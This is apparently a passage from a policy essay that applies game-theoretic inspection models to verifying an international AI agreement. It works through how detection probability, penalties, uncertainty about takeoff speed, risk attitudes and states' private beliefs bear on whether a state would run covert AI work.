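Avenhaus and Canty dropped the deadline. In their model, which Avenhaus summarises, a thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to find any violation. Before that, the inspector makes one or more lighter interim inspections, each of which finds an ongoing violation with probability λ. A state that goes undetected for a time Δt receives

dΔt − b

Here, unlike before, d is the gain per unit of time. Detection is certain eventually, so a state that cheats always incurs the penalty b. The state cheats only if it expects to stay hidden for at least b/d, the time it takes for the gain to offset the penalty.

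Suppose there is one interim inspection and the state sees when it happens. The state can start cheating at the beginning of the year and hope the inspection misses the violation, or it can wait until the inspection has passed. The earlier the inspection, the more attractive waiting becomes. The inspector therefore picks the date at which both plans give the state the same expected time undetected. If λ, the chance that the inspection detects a violation already under way, is 90%, that date is 5.7 months into the year, and either plan gives the state an average of 6.3 months undetected.

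With false alarms included, and time measured in years, the state complies if

b/d > (1 + fα/d)/(1 + λ)

- The left-hand side, b/d, is the time it takes to earn back the penalty.
- 1/(1 + λ) is the time a violator can expect to stay hidden when there are no false alarms. It falls from a full year if the inspection never finds anything to half a year if it always does.
- fα/d is the expected loss from a false alarm, converted into the time it would take to gain the same amount by cheating. It makes deterrence harder, as in the basic model.

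With k interim inspections and no false alarms, the expected time undetected is 1/(1 + kλ) of a year, and the state complies if this is shorter than b/d. Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 90% and that the gain from three months of cheating equals the penalty. Four interim inspections are enough, since they reduce the expected time to 2.6 months. If the gain accumulates three times as fast, it equals the penalty after one month, and the inspector needs thirteen inspections. However fast the gain accumulates, some number of inspections will deter the state in this version, because the violator never escapes the penalty. But in the critical-time model, even an inspection in every interval fails to deter if λ is below the threshold.

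Keeping the inspection date secret also helps the inspector, but only if the state cannot see the inspection happen, as with some remote surveillance. The inspector then does better to choose the date at random. If the state can see the inspection, the inspector may as well announce the date. For a single inspection that never misses a violation, Avenhaus's formulas give an expected time to detection of 4.4 months if the state cannot see the inspection, compared with 6 months if it can.

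### Continuous monitoring

Satellites, power meters and informants monitor continuously rather than in rounds, so a rate is simpler to use. The monitoring rate, m, is the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce during a violation. The response window, w, is the number of months after a violation starts during which detection still allows an effective response.

Divide the window into many short slices of time. In a slice of length s, the chance of a finding is about ms, so the chance of no finding is 1 − ms. Monitoring misses the violation only if every one of the w/s slices passes without a finding, which has probability (1 − ms)^(w/s). As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−mw), where e is about 2.718. The detection probability is therefore

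p = 1 − e^(−mw)

Turned round, the formula gives the monitoring rate needed for a chosen detection probability:

m = −ln(1 − p)/w

A 90% chance of detection requires an average of −ln(0.1), or about 2.30, findings within the window. For a 12-month window, that is 2.30/12, or about 0.19 findings a month, with an average wait of 5.2 months for the first. For a 3-month window, it is about 0.77 a month, with an average wait of 1.3 months.

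| Detection probability | Findings per month, 12-month window | Findings per month, 3-month window |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| 99% | 0.38 | 1.54 |
| 99.9% | 0.58 | 2.30 |

Combining the formula with the deterrence threshold shows that a state complies if

mw > ln(1 + d/b)

The required monitoring rate grows slowly with the gain, doubling when d/b rises from 9 to 99. It is much more sensitive to the window, and quadruples when w is cut to a quarter. A fast takeoff might shorten the window as well as raise the gain, a possibility that also matters for Gan's model.

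The formula assumes that the rate is constant and that the chance of detection each month doesn't depend on what happened before. That is optimistic if a state has found a lasting blind spot. If analysts cannot tell a hidden data centre from a warehouse in January's satellite images, they will probably fail in February for the same reason. Then m is close to zero for this violation, even if the same monitoring would quickly expose others, and a longer window hardly raises the chance of detection.

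### How nuclear inspectors set their targets

The IAEA bases its inspections on an amount of material and a time. The amount is the significant quantity, roughly the smallest amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, which is about 8 kilograms for plutonium. The time is the conversion time, which according to Avenhaus and Krieger ranges from seven days for plutonium metal to one year for low-enriched uranium. The closer the material is to a usable weapon, the sooner inspectors need to notice that some is missing.

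Avenhaus and Krieger show how such targets translate into inspections at European stores of spent reactor fuel. A store holds between 80 and 190 sealed casks, each with 19 fuel elements. A single element contains about one significant quantity of plutonium, so one broken seal could mean that enough plutonium for a bomb has been taken. Inspectors may visit every three months, and at the end of the year they verify the whole inventory. If they check half the seals at random on a visit, they have a 50% chance of finding the broken one.

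Inspectors can then use the game to work out how to trade the number of visits against the thoroughness of each. Suppose a store has 100 casks, checking a seal takes five minutes, and the aim is an expected detection time of six months. Inspectors can achieve this in several ways.

| Interim visits per year | Seals checked per visit | Seals checked in total | Checking time per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
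| 1 | 84 | 84 | 7 hours |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | 46 | 138 | 3 hours 50 minutes |

A single long visit takes the least work overall, but inspectors on a one-day visit may have only two or three hours to check seals. If a long visit requires an overnight stay, more frequent visits could be cheaper.

Avenhaus and Krieger report that the IAEA instead fixes the probability of detection at the same value however many visits there are. Governments agree on the frequency and procedures of inspections, and these determine the budget. Game theory has thus had limited influence on these targets, even in the field for which researchers developed many of the models.

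The conversion time also doesn't measure b or d, so it can't be used to determine what probability of detection would deter a particular government. An AI agreement would need an equivalent measure, such as the shortest time in which a hidden project could get too far ahead for rivals to respond. Nuclear engineers can estimate how long it takes to process a known material, but there is no known procedure for gaining a decisive advantage in AI on which to base a similar estimate.

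Nuclear inspections have also had blind spots. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the older IAEA system concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. More frequent visits to the declared sites would have done little to reveal them. All the weapons programmes that the system missed came to light or ended before they produced a bomb, but Iraq came close, and governments greatly strengthened the system afterwards. Baker finds no known major failure under the strongest version of the system, although it has faced few known attempts at serious violations.

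### Gains that jump

In Avenhaus and Canty's model, a violator gains the same amount every month. This assumption fits a factory that saves money every day by polluting a river. But covert AI work might bring little for a long time and then a great deal at once, for example when a hidden project first automates most of its own research.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the timing matters. Suppose monitoring detects violations at a rate of 0.19 a month and the penalty is 6. If cheating brings in 1 a month until detection, and the state incurs the penalty however late detection comes, it expects to gain about 5.2 and lose 6, so it complies. Now suppose that, with the same monitoring and penalty, cheating brings in nothing for 12 months and then 100, after which nobody can impose the penalty. The state has a 10% chance of reaching that point undetected, so its expected payoff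 from cheating is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 6 = 4.6, and it cheats.

With a jump of this kind, finding the project in the eleventh month is as good for the inspector as finding it in the first, if a response takes effect immediately. The average detection time is then a poor guide, because a few violations that stay hidden past the jump can outweigh many that inspectors find early. The critical-time model and the formula for p suit this case better, but both require the analyst to specify when the jump would come, and even a state starting a covert project might not know that.

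## What if the state considering cheating does not know what it would gain?

A government planning covert AI work cannot know the value of d, because it depends on how fast takeoff is, which nobody can predict with confidence. Suppose the government and the inspector are equally unsure, and both give fast takeoff the probability q. (An inspector who does not know what the government believes has a further problem.) Suppose also that the penalty b and the detection probability p are the same however fast takeoff is. Both might be lower in a fast takeoff, but holding them fixed isolates the effect of not knowing the gain.

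### Why only the average gain matters

Economists call a decision-maker risk-neutral if it judges a gamble solely by its average payoff. A risk-neutral state that does not know its gain can work out the average, written E[d], by weighting each possible gain by its probability:

E[d] = (1 − q) × slow gain + q × fast gain

Its expected payoff from cheating is the same as in the basic model, with E[d] in place of d:

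expected payoff from cheating = (1 − p)E[d] − pb

The threshold changes in the same way, so the state complies if

p > E[d]/(b + E[d])

The result holds for any number of scenarios. It also means that a wider spread of possible gains around the same average does not change the threshold. If the penalty is 10, a state that is sure to gain 54.5 from an undetected violation has a threshold of 84.5%. The threshold is the same for a state with a 90% chance of gaining 5 and a 10% chance of gaining 500, and for one with a 99% chance of gaining nothing and a 1% chance of gaining 5,450.

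Uncertainty about q, the chance of fast takeoff, does not change the decision either, because only the average estimate matters. If half of a government's advisers put q at 2% and the other half at 18%, and the government trusts both groups equally, it should act as if q were 10%.

Expected utility theory justifies the use of averages even though takeoff happens only once and a government cannot count on good and bad results evening out over many attempts. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the average of some numerical measure of value, called utility. One condition, transitivity, is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The theorem covers single gambles as well as repeated ones. Utility need not be proportional to money or to months of lead;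 a state is risk-neutral in the special case where it is proportional.

Gary Becker applied this theory to crime in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), where a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Polinsky and Shavell give the risk-neutral version in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005), where a person breaks the law if the gain exceeds the expected fine. In their model a caught offender keeps the gain, so b is the fine minus the gain, as it is for Avenhaus's fare dodgers. With this value of b, their rule is equivalent to the deterrence threshold.

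The average gain can also replace the known gain in models where the gain grows until detection. Avenhaus and Krieger analyse a year with possible inspections after three, six and nine months. The inspector can use only one of these dates, but a final inspection at the end of the year finds any violation. Both sides fix their plans in advance. The inspector's best plan is to choose the first date with probability 1/3, the second with probability 1/2 and the third with probability 1/6. A violation then stays hidden for at most 5.5 months on average, and the state complies if the gain would take longer than that to equal the penalty. A state that does not know how fast the gain would grow can use the average rate, provided that the rate does not affect how soon inspectors find the violation.

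The probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 do not depend on the gain or the penalty. Avenhaus and Krieger call a plan like this robust, because the inspector can follow it without knowing whether the gain is small enough for the state to comply. Not knowing the gain makes it harder to judge how many inspections an agreement needs, but in this game it does not change the best way to use the one available. Several of their other games have robust plans only if there are no false alarms.

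### An illustrative example

The following numbers are invented. The penalty is 10, an undetected violation brings a gain of 5 in a slow takeoff and 500 in a fast one, and the probability of fast takeoff is 10%. The average gain is

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 500 = 54.5

and the threshold is 54.5/64.5, or 84.5%. If the state were sure of a slow takeoff, the threshold would be 5/15, or 33.3%. If it were sure of a fast one, the threshold would be 500/510, or 98.0%.

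At 84.5% detection, a state that cheats breaks even on average. It expects to lose about 7.7 if takeoff is slow and to gain about 69 if takeoff is fast. Almost all of the incentive to cheat comes from the possibility that takeoff is fast and inspectors also miss the violation, which has only about a 1.6% chance of happening.

| Probability of fast takeoff (q) | Average gain | Share of the average gain due to fast takeoff | Deterrence threshold |
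|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0% | 33.3% |
| 1% | 9.95 | 50% | 49.9% |
| 5% | 29.75 | 84% | 74.8% |
| 10% | 54.5 | 92% | 84.5% |
| 50% | 252.5 | 99% | 96.2% |
| 100% | 500 | 100% | 98.0% |

A 1% chance of fast takeoff adds as much to the average gain from cheating as a 99% chance of slow takeoff. Increasing the probability of fast takeoff, q, from 0 to 1% raises the detection threshold by more than 16 percentage points, while increasing q from 50% to 100% raises it by less than 2. How much detection an agreement needs therefore depends more on whether a government can rule out fast takeoff than on whether fast takeoff is likely.

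For a given detection probability, the state complies only if it thinks fast takeoff is unlikely enough. At 90% detection, its average gain from cheating must be below 90, or nine times the penalty. The average gain is 5 + 495q, where q is the probability the state assigns to fast takeoff, so q must be below 85/495, or about 17%. The limit is about 1% at 50% detection, 7% at 80%, and 37% at 95%.

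These limits call for fairly precise estimates. An adviser who calls fast takeoff "fairly unlikely" might mean 10% or 20%. If the chance of detection is 90%, a government that takes the phrase to mean 10% expects to lose 3.55 by cheating, while one that takes it to mean 20% expects to gain 1.4.

Under the formula for continuous monitoring, an inspector must average ln(1.5), or 0.41, findings within the response window to deter a state that is sure of slow takeoff. A 10% chance of fast takeoff raises this to ln(6.45), or 1.86. With a 12-month window, the required monitoring rate rises from 0.03 to 0.16 findings a month. If the inspector instead kept the probability of detection at 33.3%, the penalty would have to rise from 10 to 109 to deter the state.

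### Why averaging the thresholds gives the wrong answer

An analyst might work out the threshold for each scenario and then take the average, weighted by probability. In the example this gives

0.9 × 33.3% + 0.1 × 98.0% = 39.8%

which is less than half the correct figure. At 39.8% detection, the state expects to gain about 28.8 by cheating, so it has a strong incentive to cheat.

The error arises because the threshold is a concave function of the gain, meaning that it rises more slowly as the gain grows. Increasing the gain from 5 to 54.5 raises the threshold by 51 percentage points. Increasing it from 54.5 to 500, a step nine times as long, raises the threshold by less than 14 points, since no threshold can exceed 100%. The fast scenario's threshold therefore reflects little of the size of its gain. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function's values is never greater than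 its value at the average. Averaging thresholds therefore understates the detection required whenever the gain is uncertain.

| Probability of fast takeoff (q) | Average of the two thresholds | Correct threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34.0% | 49.9% |
| 5% | 36.6% | 74.8% |
| 10% | 39.8% | 84.5% |
| 50% | 65.7% | 96.2% |

Averaging the required odds avoids this problem because, in the basic model, the odds of detection must exceed d/b, which grows in proportion to the gain. The required odds are 0.5 to 1 in a slow takeoff and 50 to 1 in a fast one. Their weighted average is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.45 to 1, or a detection probability of 84.5%.

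We can also get the right answer by weighting each threshold by its probability times its stake. The stake is b + d, the difference in payoff between getting away with cheating and getting caught, which is 15 in a slow takeoff and 510 in a fast one. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 13.5 and 51, so the fast scenario gets 79% of the weight although its probability is only 10%.

Planning for the most likely scenario is a cruder form of the same mistake. It would set the probability of detection at 33.3%, and a government that gave fast takeoff even a 1% chance would then do better by cheating.

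### States that are not risk-neutral

A government may not value a gain of 500 a hundred times as much as a gain of 5. Once a country is safe from every rival, a larger lead might matter little to it. Its utility then rises more slowly than the gain, which makes it risk-averse. One can measure its utility from the gambles it would accept. If it is indifferent between a certain gain of 100 and an even chance of 500 or nothing, then 500 is worth twice as much to it as 100.

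In an extreme case, a state might value any gain above 100 the same as a gain of 100. It would then prefer a certain gain of 100 to a chance at 500 that carried even the slightest risk of getting less than 100. The fast scenario's gain of 500 now counts as 100, so the average value of the gain is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5, and the threshold falls from 84.5% to 14.5/24.5, or about 59%.

The sudden cutoff at 100 is artificial, but a smooth curve gives almost the same answer. Suppose the utility of a gain or loss x is 100(1 − e^(−x/100)), which is close to x for small amounts and levels off towards 100 for large ones. A gain of 5 is then worth 4.9, a gain of 500 is worth 99.3, and a penalty of 10 counts as a loss of 10.5. These values give a threshold of 58%.

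| Value the state places on a gain of 500 | Average value of the gain | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.5 | 59.2% |
| 250 | 29.5 | 74.7% |
| 500 (risk-neutral) | 54.5 | 84.5% |
| 1,000 | 104.5 | 91.3% |

The last row describes a state that values a small chance of an enormous prize at more than its average payoff. A state that exaggerates small probabilities behaves in much the same way. If it treats a 10% chance of fast takeoff as 20%, its threshold is 91.2%.

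If a state is not risk-neutral, the spread of the gain matters as well as its average. The state that sees no added value in gains above 100 would be more tempted by a certain gain of 54.5 than by the gamble between 5 and 500 with the same average, because most of that average comes from the 500, which the state values no more than 100. A state drawn to long odds would prefer the gamble.

Risk aversion can also make the penalty a stronger deterrent. Polinsky and Shavell assume that offenders know the gain but not whether they will be fined. A large fine hurts risk-averse people disproportionately, so they are easier to deter than risk-neutral people. If a government in the example minds a penalty of 10 as much as a risk-neutral one would mind 20, the threshold falls from 84.5% to 73%, even if the government values the possible gains in full.

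Their theory also bears on how to combine detection and punishment. If offenders are risk-neutral and collecting fines is free, the cheapest policy is to set the highest possible fine and catch few people. Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, were the first to prove that a lower fine may be better when people are risk-averse, because a very high one imposes more risk on those who still offend. This reasoning counts the offender's welfare as part of society's. The parties to an AI agreement might care less about a violator's welfare, but a limit on the penalties they can impose would still force them to rely on detection.

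Real offenders may not be risk-averse. Becker pointed out that if a risk-neutral offender keeps the proceeds when caught, a 1% rise in the probability of conviction deters as much as a 1% rise in the punishment. The rise in probability deters more if the offender likes risk, and less if the offender dislikes it. Judges widely believed that the probability mattered more, and early estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States usually supported them. Becker inferred that offenders on the whole prefer risk, at least at the levels of punishment they face.

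The same inference does not hold for covert AI work, because detection in the inspection game takes away the gain from cheating as well as bringing the penalty. Even a risk-neutral state therefore responds more to the probability of detection than to the size of the penalty. In the example, a 1% rise in the detection probability (from 84.5% to 85.3%) lowers the expected payoff from cheating by about 0.54, while a 1% rise in the penalty lowers it by about 0.08. A government that worried mainly about getting caught, and little about the sanctions, would not necessarily be risk-seeking.

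Inspectors have more reason to study the inspected state's attitude to risk than their own. Deutsch and Golany (2018) compared games with risk-averse and risk-neutral players in *The effect of risk aversion on the outcomes of inspection games*. The inspected party's risk aversion changed both sides' equilibrium strategies, whereas the inspector's changed only the inspected party's strategy.

Risk aversion can increase violations in some games. *Risk aversion and the punishment paradox in a crime game* (Amir, Bose and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which, in the mixed equilibrium, more risk-averse people commit more crime, heavier punishment increases crime, and larger rewards reduce it. Like Tsebelis's penalty puzzle, these results depend on the players adjusting their strategies to one another, so they do not apply when the inspector has committed to a detection probability.

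### Gains with no upper limit

The fast gain of 500 is an arbitrary figure, and on some views a decisive advantage would be worth far more. Suppose the probability of fast takeoff is only 0.1%, but the gain is a million. The average gain is then about 1,005 and the threshold is 99.0%, which is higher than if the state were certain to gain 500. If the possible gains grow faster than their probabilities shrink, the average has no upper limit, and the threshold E[d]/(b + E[d]) approaches 100%.

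The St. Petersburg game, a gambling problem that Daniel Bernoulli analysed in 1738, has the same structure. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the average prize, because each extra toss doubles the prize and halves its probability. The average is therefore infinite, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that a gambler who maximized average winnings would pay any finite price to play. The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that "few of us would pay even $25 to enter such a game".

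Suppose the gain from covert AI work follows the same pattern and the penalty is 10. If the series stops after 10 possible gains, the average gain is 10 and the threshold detection probability is 50%. If it stops after 90, the threshold is 90%, and after 990 it is 99%. If it never stops, no detection probability below certainty will deter a risk-neutral state. Yet the state would have a 50% chance of gaining only 2 and a 75% chance of gaining no more than 4.

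The example with a gain of a million involves no infinity and still raises the threshold to 99%. The objection that nothing on Earth is worth an infinite amount fairly applies to the infinite series, but not to this example. The issue is whether a government's utility rises in proportion to gains of that size.

Bernoulli's solution was that each further dollar matters less to someone who already has many. That gives the original game a modest value, but the Wikipedia article *St. Petersburg paradox* credits the mathematician Karl Menger with showing that it fails for other versions of the game. If utility can rise without limit, however slowly, one can design a game whose prizes grow fast enough to make the average utility infinite, so only an upper bound on utility rules out every such game.

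With a bound of M, the threshold cannot exceed M/(b + M), whatever the state believes about takeoff. For the state that values nothing at more than 100, this limit is 100/110, or 91%. With a bound below 90, a detection probability of 90% would deter the state even if it were certain of fast takeoff. The 0.1% chance of gaining a million would also have little effect, raising the threshold only from 33.3% to 33.8% with a bound of 100.

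The foundations of decision theory also support bounded utility. The statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility from axioms about preferences, and these axioms imply that utility is bounded. A forum post, *Utility need not be bounded*, accepts the proof but attributes the bound to Savage's choice of axioms. It proposes replacement axioms that give the same probabilities and utilities in every case Savage's cover, but also permit unbounded utility. Consistent preferences alone may therefore not require utility to be bounded.

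Limiting how much the state can value a gain also has a drawback. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A theory can avoid both only by giving up transitivity. The state that values no gain at more than 100 is timid, because it would choose a 50% chance of gaining 100 over a 49.9% chance of gaining a million.

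Beckstead and Thomas ask how one ought to value small chances of enormous gains, but an inspector needs to predict what a government will do. People's refusal to pay much to play the St. Petersburg game suggests that remote, enormous prizes do not dominate their choices. This is weaker evidence about governments, which sometimes risk a great deal on unlikely successes. An inspector who assumes a low bound on how much a government could value success therefore rules out much of the temptation to cheat by assumption.

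Nicolas Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, instead attributed the refusal to people's neglect of unlikely events. This neglect could help an inspector, depending on which event the government considers. Suppose detection in the main example is 80% and the government ignores anything with a probability below 3%. The chance that takeoff is fast and inspectors also miss the violation is 2%, so a government that looks at this combined outcome ignores it and complies. A government that first considers the speed of takeoff won't ignore the 10% chance that it will be fast. It then counts the gain of 500, expects to come out 2.9 ahead, and cheats.

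## What if the inspector does not know what the state believes, or the state learns more later?

So far the inspector and the state have shared one estimate of q, the probability of fast takeoff. But the state may know more than the inspector, for example from unpublished results in its own laboratories, or it may read the same evidence differently. Game theorists call such knowledge private information, and call each possible version of the state a type. An inspector who cannot tell the types apart has to choose one detection probability for all of them.

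### A state that knows how takeoff will go

In the earlier example, the penalty is 10, the gain from cheating is 5 in a slow takeoff or 500 in a fast one, and the chance of a fast takeoff is 10%. Suppose the state knows which takeoff is coming, but the inspector knows only the 10% chance. The state then complies if the chance of detection is above 33.3% when it expects a slow takeoff, or above 98.0% when it expects a fast one.

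| Detection probability | Chance of cheating if the state does not know how takeoff will go | Chance of cheating if it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 33.3% to 84.5% | 100% | 10% |
| 84.5% to 98.0% | 0% | 10% |
| Above 98.0% | 0% | 0% |

The state's knowledge helps the inspector in the second row. At 60% detection, for instance, an ignorant state cheats in the hope of a fast takeoff, but an informed state complies nine times out of ten because it knows that it would gain only 5 by cheating. In the third row, the state's knowledge hurts the inspector. At 84.5% detection, an ignorant state breaks even by cheating, while an informed state that faces a fast takeoff expects to gain about 69.

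When the chance of detection is between 33.3% and 98.0%, increasing it within that range does not deter any more violations, but it does catch more of them. For example, raising it from 40% to 84.5% leaves the chance of an attempt at 10% but cuts the chance of a successful violation from 6% to 1.6%.

Asking the state what it expects would not help, because a state that expected fast takeoff would have reason to forecast slow takeoff if doing so brought fewer inspections. The inspector can, however, learn from a clean record. Suppose the chance of detection is 84.5% and the response window passes without a finding. Either takeoff is slow and the state complied, which had a 90% chance, or takeoff is fast and the state cheated and escaped, which had a 1.6% chance. The probability of a hidden violation is therefore 1.6/91.6, or about 1.7%, down from 10% at the start. But any hidden violation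 would be a successful one in a fast takeoff, which is the outcome the inspector most wanted to prevent.

### States with different beliefs

A government's private beliefs about takeoff can matter even when it is uncertain. Detection of 84.5% was enough for the government whose advisers were split between 2% and 18%. If those two estimates instead belong to two different governments, the first needs 59.8% detection to comply and the second needs 90.4%. At 84.5%, the second government expects to be about 6 better off by cheating. An inspector can average the opinions inside one government, because it makes one decision, but not the opinions of two governments that decide separately.

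For any detection probability there is a cut-off belief, above which a state cheats. Write S for the gain in a slow takeoff and F for the gain in a fast one. A state that gives fast takeoff probability q has an average gain of S + q(F − S), and it breaks even when

(1 − p)[S + q(F − S)] = pb

Solving for q gives the cut-off:

q* = [pb/(1 − p) − S]/(F − S)

This cut-off generalizes the limits on q in the previous section, such as 17% at 90% detection. It rises faster as p approaches 98.0%, where it reaches 100% and even a state certain of fast takeoff complies.

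To predict how many states would cheat, the inspector also needs to estimate how beliefs vary between states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of possible governments whose q is above any value x is (1 − x)⁹. The average q is then 10%, as before, but half of the governments have a q below about 7%, and a few have a far higher one. At 84.5% detection, governments with a q above 10% would cheat, and they make up 0.9⁹, or 39%, of the total.

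More detection costs money, so the inspector must weigh the cost against the share of states still willing to cheat. Suppose the inspector loses 100 from a missed violation and 10 from a detected one, and monitoring costs 1 per expected finding within the response window. The expected number of findings is −ln(1 − p), from the formula for continuous monitoring.

| Detection probability | Cut-off belief | Share of states that cheat | Cost of monitoring | Expected loss from violations | Total |
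|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7% | 52% | 1.61 | 14.47 | 16.08 |
| 84.5% | 10% | 39% | 1.86 | 9.28 | 11.14 |
| 90% | 17% | 18% | 2.30 | 3.49 | 5.79 |
| 95% | 37% | 1.5% | 3.00 | 0.21 | 3.21 |
| 98.0% | 100% | 0% | 3.93 | 0 | 3.93 |

The total is lowest at about 95.3%, where roughly 1% of states would still cheat. Deterring them too would add 0.87 to the cost of monitoring but reduce the expected loss by only 0.14.

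This answer depends heavily on how many governments hold extreme beliefs, and the inspector has little evidence about that. Take the informed state again, which has a 10% chance of being certain of fast takeoff. With the same costs, the inspector's best option that leaves that type undeterred is 89% detection, for a total of 4.20. Raising detection to 98.0% deters that type as well and lowers the total to 3.93. If the chance were 5%, the inspector would do better to stop at 78%, for a total of 3.00, and accept that a state certain of fast takeoff would cheat.

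An inspector that distrusts any estimate of how beliefs vary across governments could plan for the worst case instead. If it is confident that no government puts the probability of fast takeoff, q, above 18%, it needs a 90.4% chance of detecting cheating. If it cannot rule out a government that is certain of fast takeoff, it needs a 98.0% chance, however rare such governments are.

### Games with unknown types

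Models of inspector leadership usually assume that the inspector knows the other side's payoffs. Avenhaus, Akira Okada and Zamir extended them to games of incomplete information, in which one player does not know another's payoffs or some other relevant fact about that player. Their chapter, "Inspector Leadership With Incomplete Information", appeared in *Game Equilibrium Models IV* (1991), edited by Reinhard Selten.

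In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992), the inspector knows the payoffs and announces the false alarm probability that leaves the state indifferent, as in the leadership game described earlier. That probability depends on d, so it is different for a state with a gain of 5 and one with a gain of 500. If the inspector announces the probability for the smaller gain, the state with the larger gain cheats. If it announces the probability for the larger gain, it accuses more innocent states than it would need to if every gain were small.

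Computer scientists who work on policing and airport security have studied the same difficulty using Bayesian Stackelberg games. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a plan that a follower can observe before acting, so inspector leadership is an example. "Bayesian" means that the leader knows the probability of each follower type but not which type it faces. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) tested methods for finding the leader's best plan in a game between a guard and a robber. The guard patrols two houses out of several, in a random order, and the robber knows the probability of each route but not which one the guard will take that night. If the robber's chosen house is on the route and the guard arrives in time, the robber loses a fixed amount. Otherwise the robber gains the value of the goods. The loss, the probability that the guard arrives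 in time and the gain correspond to b, p and d in an inspection game. Robber types differ in how much they value the goods in each house or fear being caught.

One can turn such a game into an ordinary one by treating the robber's type as a chance event. The guard then faces a single combined opponent, whose plan specifies what each type would do. The number of combined plans grows exponentially with the number of types. With fourteen types and four houses, there are 4¹⁴, or about 268 million. Each type responds to the guard's plan independently of the others, and Paruchuri and colleagues used this to avoid listing the combined plans. They wrote the problem as one mixed-integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and proved that its solution is optimal. With four houses, their method handled all fourteen types within 400 seconds,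 while two older methods got no further than five types in half an hour. The method became the core of ARMOR, a scheduling system then on trial at Los Angeles International Airport.

The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. It is hard because there are many places to guard as well as many types. An inspector who chooses only one overall detection probability can compare thresholds, as in the example, but one who has to divide inspectors among hundreds of data centres, chip factories and laboratories faces the NP-hard problem.

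The robber in these tests also cannot choose to stay home, so the guard can influence which house the robber picks and improve the odds of an arrest, but cannot prevent the attempt. To study deterrence, an analyst would have to add compliance as an action with a payoff of zero. The general method allows this because it works for any list of actions.

A short list of types is a crude way to describe payoffs that experts can only estimate. Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe (2011), in *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, let the defender hold a continuous probability distribution, such as a normal curve, over each of the attacker's payoffs. No exact method was available for such games, so they compared five approximate ones. They also tried two simple plans, one that guarded every target with equal probability and one that treated the average of each distribution as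 the true payoff.

In games with five targets and one guard, planning on the averages did badly, often worse than guarding every target equally. It did somewhat better in games with up to 100 targets but stayed well behind the better approximations. The most successful method drew thousands of possible attackers at random, then added protection in small steps, each time where it helped the defender most. It found the best plan in over 90% of the small games.

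The result is poor probably because the best plan against known payoffs leaves the attacker almost indifferent between several targets. If the real payoffs are slightly different, the attacker strikes somewhere the defender did not expect. The 84.5% detection probability in the example has the same weakness. It leaves a state with the average belief exactly indifferent between cheating and complying, so any state that believes the gain is higher is tempted to cheat. An inspector who does not know the state's belief therefore should not rely on the average gain, even though it is the right number for a state that does not know its own gain.

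Yin and Tambe combined separate types with continuous uncertainty about payoffs, and allowed for errors in how the leader carries out its plan and how the follower observes it. Observation errors matter for deterrence because a state responds to the detection probability it perceives. If inspectors would catch 96% of violations but a government believes they would catch 80%, it is deterred only up to a cut-off belief of 7%, instead of the 47% that would apply if it knew the true rate.

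Some work on unknown types concerns resources rather than payoffs. McCann and Dahan (2025) analyse an inspector who searches several locations for illegal items, where neither side knows how many resources the other has. An AI inspector might likewise not know how many undeclared chips a state owns. In McCann and Dahan's game, one side's gain is the other's loss and the adversary always hides something, so the model can be used to plan a search but not to predict whether it would deter cheating.

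### Learning after signature

A state that signs an agreement without knowing how takeoff will go may find out later. It can comply, watch AI progress, and start covert AI work only if takeoff begins to look fast. A detection probability based on the state's average gain from cheating, as estimated at signing, does not deter this plan.

Suppose, in the same example, that AI systems have an 80% chance of taking over most AI research within two years of signature if takeoff is going to be fast, and a 10% chance if it is going to be slow. The overall chance that this happens is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 17%. If it happens, the probability of fast takeoff rises from 10% to 0.08/0.17, or 47%. If it does not, the probability falls to 0.02/0.83, or 2.4%.

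| When the state decides | Probability of fast takeoff | Average gain | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signature | 10% | 54.5 | 84.5% |
| Two years later, if the sign has appeared | 47% | 238 | 96.0% |
| Two years later, if it has not | 2.4% | 16.9 | 62.9% |

At signature, cheating under 84.5% detection has an expected payoff of zero. The state does better to wait and cheat only if the sign appears. The sign has a 17% chance of appearing, and the state would then expect to gain 28.4 by cheating. Otherwise it complies and loses nothing, so waiting is worth 0.17 × 28.4, or about 4.8. The inspector therefore faces a 17% chance of a violation that the calculation at signature seemed to rule out.

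The average of the two later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is still 10%, as consistent updating requires. But the state can wait to learn more and then act on whichever belief it holds, so the inspector has to deter it in both cases. If the detection probability cannot change over the life of the agreement, it must exceed the threshold for the highest belief the state might come to hold. That threshold is 96.0% here, and it would be 98.0% if the evidence could become conclusive.

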